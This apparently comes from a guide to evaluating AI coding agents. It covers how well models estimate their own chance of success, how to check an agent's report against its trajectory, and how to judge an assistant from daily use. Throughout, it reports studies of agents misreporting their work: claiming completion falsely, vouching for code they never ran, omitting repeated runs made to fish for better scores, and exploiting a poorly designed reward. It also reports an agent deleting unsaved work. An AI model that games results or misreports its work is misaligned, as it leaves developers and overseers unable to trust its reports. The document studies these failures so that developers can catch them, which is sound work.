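Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half the contracts and began to make a profit, while GPT-4.1 went on accepting too many. Sonnet had become more cautious, but it was no better at telling the tasks it would complete from those it would fail. All the models continued to estimate their chance of success at above 50%, though they failed half the time. Reminding a model of its failures may therefore make it accept fewer tasks without improving its judgment of whether it can fix a particular bug.

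In a third experiment, ten models estimated their chances of success after every step on SWE-bench Verified tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. But in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, confidence fell during the run, perhaps because a separate agent was watching for signs of trouble. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better than the others.

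### Whether newer models are better

More recent results are better on average, though they come from different tasks. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked four models how confident they were after attempting SWE-bench Verified. The last two columns show the results after the researchers adjusted the estimates using a record of each model's past results.

| Model | Tasks solved | AUROC as stated | ECE as stated | AUROC with record | ECE with record |
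|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 40% | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

These estimates separate successes from failures much better than those on SWE-bench Pro. *EET* (2026) found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Patches that the models rated above 90 passed 64% to 93% of the time, depending on the setup, and those rated below 40 passed 9% to 14% of the time. But SWE-bench Verified is easier than SWE-bench Pro, so a model that always estimated 80% would look better calibrated on it simply because it would solve more tasks.

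At least one newer model tends to underrate itself. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild programs for ProgramBench and then score their own work out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high. Claude Opus 5 mostly scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. But on one very hard program, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70 and actually scored 7 and 14.5.

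Small models remain especially unreliable at predicting their own success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 points, and two small models did so by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

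Even the newest models still accept convincing but wrong patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They judged 55 of these patches wrong by stricter standards. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, where it rejected only 6% of the correct ones. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the wrong patches the bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked.

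*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports an even weaker result for models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. When asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Both studies asked for a verdict, not a probability, so they don't measure calibration. Still, they suggest that a model will express doubt about clumsy failures more often than about plausible ones, which a busy reviewer most needs help catching.

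Some newer models are less overconfident, but models still have difficulty judging individual patches. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and none repeated Kaddour and colleagues' experiment on the same tasks.

### Training and track records

Developers can train a model to estimate its chance of success better by rewarding accurate estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used the reward 1 − (c − y)², which is based on the Brier score, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is 30%, a model gets the highest average reward by stating 30%.

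This training cut a small model's ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 on simulated household tasks. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which a team would need it to do when choosing between several patches. The reward also has to be well designed. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that a model could exploit a poorly designed reward, lowering its accuracy on harder questions.

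Most teams can't retrain the models they use, but they can record how confident a model said it was on each task and whether it succeeded. For each new task, Zhang and colleagues found 50 similar past tasks on which the model had stated a similar confidence, and calculated the share it had solved. They also showed the model these cases, asked for a new estimate, and averaged that estimate with the share. This improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates a great deal and Claude Sonnet 4.6's hardly at all.

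The record needs independent grades. When the models graded their own past work, the record was worse than one with no grades, because they marked the failures they were most confident about as successes.

### Testing the estimates on one's own bugs

A team with a private test like the language institute's can collect estimates at little extra cost:

1. Before any run, write down the exact question. Barkan and colleagues asked how likely the model was to solve the problem correctly in a single attempt, and told it to reply only with a percentage. Count successes by the grading rule the team has already written for its test.
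2. Ask once before the run, in a separate session, so that the question doesn't affect the work. When the patch is finished, ask a new session to look for faults and then give an estimate. Keep the two sets of estimates apart.
3. Run every bug, including those with low estimates. If the team skips these, it will never learn whether the low estimates were right.
4. Grade the patches without looking at the estimates.
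5. Compare the average estimate with the success rate, and calculate the AUROC with a confidence interval. Resampling whole bugs, as in the bootstrap for comparing models, will give the interval.
6. Choose a cutoff for lighter review using half of the bugs, then test it on the other half without changing it. *READY or Not* (2026) uses a similar procedure for business agents, and approves a cutoff only if the lower end of the confidence interval on the unused cases meets the target.

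Sixty bugs are enough for only a rough measurement. If the agent fixes 30 of them and the AUROC is 0.70, the 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.83. That result would justify reading the patches with the lowest estimates first, or giving them to the most experienced developer. If the interval includes 0.5, the team should ignore the estimates and review every patch with the same care.

The team would need much stronger evidence to skip review. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the patches above the cutoff are bad, it would need about 59 such patches in the unused half, all correct. The institute's whole test has only 60 bugs, so its developers should keep reading every patch. They should also start a new record when they change models, since Zhang and colleagues found that borrowing another model's record usually made the estimates worse at separating successes from failures.

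## Checking an agent's report of its work

A model's estimate of its own success is a weak guide to whether a particular patch works, but its report of its work contains specific claims that a developer can check against the trajectory.

Whether the repair works and whether the record supports the report are separate questions. For the language institute's due-date bug, the answers could combine in four ways:

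| | The record supports the report | The record doesn't support the report |
|---|---|---|
| **The repair works** | The agent repairs the saving and renewal code, tries both in Denver and Berlin, and reports exactly that | The agent makes the same repair and reports that it ran the whole test suite, but it ran only one file |
| **The repair fails** | The agent repairs only the saving code and reports that renewals still show the wrong date | The agent repairs only the saving code and reports that due dates are now correct everywhere |

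Agents sometimes misreport good work and sometimes report failed work honestly. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent added four files to a to-do list of six but reported a total of 14 instead of 10. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that met none of the five requirements in a crash-recovery test and scored 4 out of 100, but correctly reported that it was blocked.

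Hidden tests can catch both failed repairs in the table, but not the false claim about the test suite. That claim can cause harm later if another developer or agent relies on the report instead of checking the work.

### How often reports go beyond the evidence

Yang and colleagues took their reports from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding sessions. They drew 500 sessions at random, chose one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared each report with the record up to that point, and another verified the result. They called a claim unfaithful if it contradicted the record or went further than the record supported, but not merely because a test was missing.

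By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 of those contained three or more. Given sampling error, the share could be from about 33% to 42%. It could also be higher, because the researchers did not count claims they couldn't confirm or refute from the record.

They examined a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of claim go wrong. In each case, the agent had admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. Some claims belong to more than one category.

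| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to expect every finding, but the page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported "All clean" after reading one line of a code checker's output, which showed only that the check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio function for an app's silence without ruling out the others |
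| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

Overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims than it does here, because users quickly notice a feature that doesn't work but may never notice a wrong count or explanation. In debugging, a wrong explanation can be the more harmful mistake, because the next run may start from it.

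In the largest group of claims that overstated success, 110 in all, the agent reported that a job was complete when part of it was missing. For example, an agent that missed the renewal code might report that due dates are correct everywhere. In another 71 claims, the agent promised behavior under a condition that its code didn't handle. In 56, it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result.

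### Three reports and the checks that would have exposed them

The agent whose database routine discarded every command made the last of these mistakes. It reported that its change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them, but the record showed only that it had added calls to the routine. Starting the program with an empty database and listing the tables would have shown that they were missing.

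In another session, the agent had to update a pull request whose branch was in a fork, the contributor's own copy of the project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main project, so the pull request hadn't changed. Although the tests were good evidence about the code, they couldn't show where it had been pushed. After the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts, the agent tried another branch name before it found its mistake. Comparing the latest commit on the pull request with the agent's own would have revealed the mistake immediately.

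A third agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that it was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its output showed an older commit because the old program was still running and the new build hadn't started. Here too, the decisive check was to compare two commit numbers.

Agents may overlook such problems because some mistakes trigger an immediate error message and others trigger none. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carry out tasks such as ordering stock in business software. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. In one task, the rules allowed orders only from American vendors. The agent chose companies with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, and because the code ran without an error, nothing alerted the agent that it might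 have broken the rule.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training teaches agents to treat a task as complete once the code runs. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the cases above. It would also apply to the due-date bug, where the program shows the wrong day without an error message.

### What it costs to sort out a false report

Yang and colleagues traced what happened in 286 of the disputed cases. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and about five and a half minutes, but one in ten cases took more than 32 minutes.

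These times don't include the user's own reading, thinking and typing, so users lost more time than the figures show. But some of the work, such as pushing the merged code to the contributor's fork, would have been necessary even after an honest report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though some were probably annoyed more by the broken software than by the report.

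### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to check reports. The model receives the full report and the trajectory up to that point, but none of the user's later complaints. It picks out each checkable claim and searches the record for relevant evidence, guided by the four categories of error. For a claim of success, for instance, it checks whether the evidence covers everything the agent said it had finished. It then gives a verdict on each claim, with the evidence and a reason.

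For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The last two rows of this table are estimates based on the published rates, which imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims that it flagged) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
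| Precision (share of its flags that were correct) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Unfaithful claims missed | about 63 | about 195 |
| False alarms | about 42 | about 78 |

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the plain request found nothing clearly wrong. But FaithDetector can be too strict. It also flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterward, even though the command normally creates it.

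The improvement is large, given that both methods use the same model. FaithDetector differs from the plain request in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which differences helped. FaithDetector may also look slightly better than it is, since the researchers' own labels could share some of its errors. Still, a team that wants a model to check a report has good reason to ask it for every claim and the supporting evidence, not just a list of errors.

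Even a perfect detector of this kind would not show that a patch works. It reads the record without running the program, so it would pass an accurate report of a bad patch.

The sessions came from developers who had agreed to log their work in public projects. These developers may be unusually keen on AI, and sessions they abandoned may be missing. Nobody has tested the detector on private company code. Yang and colleagues don't break down their results by model, so the study can't show which models write the most accurate reports.

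### Claims of success and admissions of failure

An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (October 2026), coding agents had to build new AI agents from written requirements or improve existing ones. Wang, Qian and colleagues compared 61 of the coding agents' final reports with the agents' own records. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two versions of DeepSeek-V4 and the small Qwen3.6.

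| | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

If the nine contradictions had been spread randomly across the reports, the chance that all of them would fall among the claims of completion would be less than 2%. That calculation treats the reports as independent, although they came from five models working on the same 15 tasks. With only 21 reports, the true rate of false admissions could be as high as about 13%. Part of the difference may also exist because an agent that admits failure usually claims less, which leaves less to contradict. The tasks also didn't involve debugging. Still, a developer who reads "I could not get renewals to work" can reasonably believe it and decide what to do next.

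In four of the nine false reports, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the right output for both practice examples, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 reported that a web-research agent was complete and all its citations were in order, one round after receiving feedback that no citations matched.

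The other 31 claims of completion don't show that the work was good. Wang, Qian and colleagues counted a report as false only if the agent's own records contradicted it, so an agent could truthfully report success on its practice examples and still deliver something that failed on other examples. In 11 runs, agents finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the practice examples, but what they built averaged only 9.9 on the hidden ones.

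### What a report leaves out

A report can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. The benchmark was a recent method invented by people, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

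Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both models also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or came largely from existing work.

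Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so checking each claim might not have exposed the problem. A debugging agent could similarly run a test that fails at random until it passes, then report that it passes. To catch this, a developer has to read the trajectory for failed commands and repeated runs that the agent left out of its report.

### What laboratories have measured

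AI laboratories sometimes test how honestly their models report on coding work and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's testing before release. According to Digital Applied (2026), a blog that summarized Anthropic's June 2026 card, Anthropic asked models to summarize a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

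That is a large improvement, but the test only covered failures that were visible to the model in the session, so it doesn't show that fewer than 5% of Fable 5's reports contain a false claim. In many of the cases Yang and colleagues describe, the agent hadn't discovered its mistake when it wrote the report. A model could be honest about every failure it has seen and still claim too much about things it never checked.

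*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the same card, suggests this remained a problem. It describes Anthropic's findings from 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, the restricted model released alongside Fable 5. Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, and presented guesses as facts. Both accounts are secondhand, and neither covers Fable 5.2.

### Checking a report claim by claim

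A developer can check a report in five steps:

1. List the claims, and split any that cover several things. "New and renewed loans are correct in Berlin and Denver" is four claims.
2. Find the command, output or file behind each claim. Read the full output, because the agent may have looked at only part of it, as it did with the code checker.
3. Make sure the evidence applies to the right version and conditions. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it.
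4. Rerun the decisive check on the final patch. This is the check whose failure would change the decision to accept the work.
5. Look through the trajectory for failures, reruns and changed tests that the report doesn't mention.

Suppose the institute's agent writes, "The date shifted because the program saved it as a moment in universal time. It now stores plain dates. New and renewed loans are correct at every branch, and all tests pass." The developer might find this:

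| Claim | Evidence in the trajectory | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Universal time caused the shift | A script printed the stored time and the date it became in Denver | Accept it |
| The program now stores plain dates | The patch changes the saving code but not the renewal code | Send it back, because the claim is only half true |
| New loans are correct at every branch | The agent tried one new loan, in Denver | Lend a book in Berlin |
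| Renewed loans are correct at every branch | None | Renew a loan in Denver |
| All tests pass | They passed, but the agent edited the code afterward | Run them again on the final patch |

The Denver renewal is the decisive check here and would take a minute or two. Yang and colleagues recommend checking routinely, even when nothing looks suspicious, and concentrating on the claims that determine whether the team accepts, merges or deploys the work. Catching a false claim that a fix is running on the live service is more urgent than catching a wrong count of to-do files.

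The team can make reports easier to check by asking the agent to name, for each important claim, the version it tested, the conditions and the command it ran, and to list separately anything it hasn't checked. For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the test with the stand-in succeeded and that "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked". They haven't tested whether reports like this lead to better decisions.

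When a claim turns out to be false, the developer should correct it everywhere the team has stored it, such as in a ticket or progress file. Otherwise, the next agent may read that renewals work and look for the bug elsewhere.

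## Judging an assistant from daily use

Most developers judge a coding agent by working with it, not by running a test or checking every claim in its reports. After a few months they know things that benchmark scores don't cover, such as which parts of their code the agent often gets wrong and which project conventions it tends not to follow. Reproducing a failure also gives them solid evidence of it. Daily use is much weaker evidence of how much time the agent saves, whether another model would do better, or whether the agent has gotten worse since last month.

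### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

A developer who fixes a bug with an AI agent can only guess how long the fix would have taken without one. METR tested such guesses between February and June 2025 in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

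For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed they had needed about 80. The measured time was 119 minutes, a slowdown of 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Economists had forecast about 61 minutes, and machine-learning experts about 62.

The interval is wide, and the developers reported their own times, although they recorded their screens. They knew their code very well, which left less for an AI tool to add, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The slowdown was measured on these developers using early 2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more worrying for anyone relying on experience, because they made it after months of careful record-keeping.

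### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

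Both of the new intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

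Suppose a developer at the language institute has ten bugs to fix and leaves out of a trial the three on which an agent would save the most time. The trial would then compare work with and without AI only on the seven bugs where the agent helps least.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to report how much time they spent on a task, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone gets the same tasks.

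Surveys avoid these problems, but they again rely on people's guesses about how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reported in May that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

### What developers complain about

Records of real sessions show what people object to as they work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. GPT-5.4 searched them for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded almost half of these because the conversation didn't clearly support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

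| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | It turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | It built endless scrolling for a developer who wanted separate pages |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% | It confirmed that a feature was complete, but the feature failed because a database column was missing |
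| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% | It added a test that expected the wrong year |
| It misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | It blamed old settings for a failed build, when the fault was in the files that the error message named |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes have several labels. The 22.6% is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with the 37% of work reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim.

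In nine in ten episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. In 11 of the 16,118 episodes, the agent did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work that the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell. Broken instructions and misreporting made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. Misreporting can become less frequent even as its share grows. For example, if episodes fall from 10 to 5 per hundred messages while misreporting rises from 20% to 25% of them, misreporting episodes fall from 2 to 1.25 per hundred messages.

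Part of the change may also come from developers moving from agents in code editors to agents on the command line. Command-line sessions had fewer episodes per message, but a larger share of those episodes were misreporting. Within each group, the rise in misreporting was not statistically significant, but the rise in broken instructions was.

Tang and colleagues could count a problem only if the developer mentioned it, so their count leaves out bugs that nobody noticed. It would also leave out a mistake if the institute's developer saw a wrong line in the agent's patch and fixed it without comment. People are more likely to object to an ignored instruction than to a small coding mistake they can fix in seconds, so faulty code is probably more common than the table suggests.

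The reported rate of pushback also depends heavily on how researchers count it. Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per hundred messages in command-line sessions, while *SWE-chat*, which supplied many of those sessions, reports pushback after 46% of messages to Claude Code. *SWE-chat* counts each corrective message, even one that only supplies missing information, whereas Tang and colleagues grouped related messages into one episode and required stronger evidence.

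Nobody can use these sessions to rank models. Most came from a tool that doesn't record which model was running, and in the rest, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses. Even a complete record could mislead, because developers may save their hardest bugs for the model they trust most, and that model would then attract more complaints.

### How much of the agent's code survives

Another way to judge an agent is by how much of its code developers keep. The first release of *SWE-chat*, in April 2026, reported that 44% of the agent's code survived into commits (saved versions of a project). The September release, which has more than three times as many sessions, puts the share at 59%. To calculate this, the researchers replayed the agent's edits in order, labeled every line it wrote and checked which of those lines were in the commit.

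The increase is weak evidence that agents improved. Between the two releases, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

Survival is an especially poor measure of debugging. Suppose an agent adds 40 lines of temporary logging to trace the due-date bug, finds the cause, removes the logging and fixes the program with two new lines. Only two of its 42 lines survive, or about 5%, although a good developer might have done the same. *SWE-chat* also gives a figure that ignores lines the agent itself removed. This agent would score 100% by that measure. The average for the September release is 65%.

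Developers may also keep bad code. In sessions where agents wrote nearly all the committed code, developers kept 65% of the agent's lines, compared with 56% where people and agents shared the writing. Yet an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security problems per line in the first group. Those developers may have kept more code because they checked it less.

The survival figures are probably too high, because the collection leaves out sessions whose work the developer abandoned entirely. A smaller error lowers them, since a developer may delete the agent's lines but reuse the idea elsewhere. But when the researchers looked at 100 deletions, they found that the code hadn't reappeared in any form in 92. The measure also stops at the commit, so it doesn't show whether the code worked a month later.

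### Complaints that a model has become worse

Users often report that a model has got worse since its launch, and some of these reports have been right. In August 2025, Claude users began to complain about weaker answers, and Anthropic eventually found three faults in the systems that run its models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that its staff had taken too long to notice the faults.

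One fault in Claude Sonnet 4 lasted from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew in the final week, according to a notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) estimates that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The other 70% could truthfully say they had seen nothing wrong, but their experience was not evidence against the complaints.

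OpenAI had a less clear-cut case that autumn, when users complained about its coding tool Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the company's engineers looked for a week and found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a fault that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

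They also found that more sessions were filling the model's context window. When that happens, Codex has the model summarize the conversation and continue from the summary, and performance fell with each summary in a session. Users had also connected more outside tools over time. Some users may therefore have noticed a real decline caused partly by how they were using Codex.

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the problem to three changes in the company's products:

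| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| A fault kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repeated itself |
| A new instruction limited the length of the model's messages | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

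Anthropic says none of this affected developers who used the same models directly through its API. Users who said Claude Code had become worse were therefore right, but Opus 4.6 itself had not become worse. The second problem could have affected a developer who returned to a session after a long lunch, but not a colleague who worked without a break.

Anthropic's tests initially missed these problems. The memory fault got past human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Reproducible examples from users eventually helped the company find the causes. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 all the relevant code, the model found the memory fault, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

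Some users had collected much better evidence than their own impressions. *Mystery solved*, a news story on the affair, reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, had published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Complaints continued after the repairs. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who had found the tool "barely usable" over the past couple of days, although Anthropic had fixed the last known problem three days before its announcement. The cause could have been another fault, a difficult task or bad luck.

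All three explanations come from the companies themselves. Their admissions are fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing faults. Outsiders have less reason to rely on a denial, such as Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand.

### Telling the causes apart

A run of bad results can have four main causes: the company changed the model or the systems that run it, the settings or the harness changed, the tasks became harder, or the developer was unlucky.

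An agent will have bad weeks by chance more often than developers expect. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of fixing any bug, and a developer gives it ten bugs a week. It will fix four or fewer in about one week in twenty, and the chance of at least one such week in three months is nearly half. Among 10,000 developers with the same workload, about 470 would have such a week at any given time, and their complaints could fill a long forum thread even if the agent had not changed.

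An agent's success rate can decline steadily because its tasks get harder. Suppose an agent fixes 90% of easy bugs and 40% of hard ones. If a fifth of a developer's bugs are hard, the agent will fix 80% overall. If the developer comes to trust the agent and gives it more difficult work, until half the bugs are hard, the same agent will fix only 65%.

People often change several things at once and then compare the results from memory. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user had moved from high to extra-high effort and still found the model less capable than before. Part of the user's evidence was that the model no longer ran for hours, but a shorter run isn't necessarily worse. Readers can't tell from this account whether the user was right.

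### A log that can answer these questions

A developer doesn't need thousands of session files to do better than memory. Domenic, who took part in METR's research, kept a short report on each of 19 tasks and noted whether AI was allowed. The institute's developers could record this for every bug they give to an agent:

| What to record | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bug and expected difficulty | Before starting | Wrong date, vague report, about half a day |
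| Model, harness version and effort | Before starting | Claude Fable 5.2 in the current Claude Code, high effort |
| Time | During the work | 50 minutes of attention, two hours in all |
| Interventions | During the work | Two corrections in the chat, one line fixed by hand |
| Result | At the end | Accepted after changes |
| Later defects | After 30 and 90 days | Renewals still wrong, found on day 12 |

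The developer should write down the expected difficulty before the agent starts, because almost any bug looks hard after an agent has failed on it. They should record the time they spend paying attention separately from the total time, since people often do other work while an agent runs. The log should include corrections made by hand and sessions that produced nothing worth keeping, which the public collections tend to omit. The developer should track every patch for later defects over the same number of days. Otherwise a new model will look better because nobody has had time to find its mistakes.

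Sometimes the developer can't be sure which model did the work. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* that Codex doesn't show which model answered each message when people use it on the command line through a ChatGPT account. The log can then record only the model the developer selected. OpenAI's API does return which model answered.

### Assigning some bugs at random

If developers choose a model for each bug, they can't tell from the log whether a model did well because it was better or because its bugs were easier. To avoid this, they can write down each bug's type and expected difficulty, set aside any bug too urgent to experiment with, and then toss a coin to choose between two models. This comparison should also be easier than METR's, because nobody has to work without AI.

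Each result should count for the model selected by the coin flip, even if the developer switches later. Suppose model A fails on a bug and model B then fixes it. The log should record a failure and the extra time for A, and no success for B. Otherwise, A's bugs could add to B's successes but never to its failures. It also helps if the colleague who reviews the patch doesn't know which model wrote it, as in METR's study of maintainers.

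Each bug goes to only one model, so this comparison needs more bugs than a test in which both models attempt all of them. If one model fixes 70% and the other 50%, a team would need about 90 bugs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 70% and 60%, it would need about 350 per model. A team with far fewer bugs will still have a record of the consequences of each failure.

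### Rerunning the same bugs every month

To notice a change in the agent itself, a team can keep about ten old bugs with hidden tests and run the agent on each three times a month. Most should be bugs that the agent nearly always fixes. If it fixes one of them 95% of the time, it would fail all three runs by chance in only one month out of 8,000. The set should also include a few bugs that the agent has never fixed, so that the team can see whether it has improved.

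The team should run the set once with its saved settings and harness version, and once with the current defaults:

| Saved settings | Current defaults | Daily work | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Worse | A change in the model or the systems that run it |
| Same | Worse | Worse | A change in the default settings or the harness |
| Same | Same | Worse | Harder tasks, longer sessions or bad luck |

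The set should also resemble real use. An ordinary rerun starts a new session and finishes without a break, so it would never have triggered the fault that deleted Claude's reasoning after an hour's pause. At least one bug should involve a long conversation that the developer leaves and later resumes.

The set is also worth rerunning whenever several people suspect a decline, because a fault can start and end between monthly runs. Anthropic's lower default effort lasted 34 days, long enough to overlap with a monthly run. The limit on message length lasted four days and lowered one score by 3%, so ten bugs would probably not have revealed it even if they had been run during those days.
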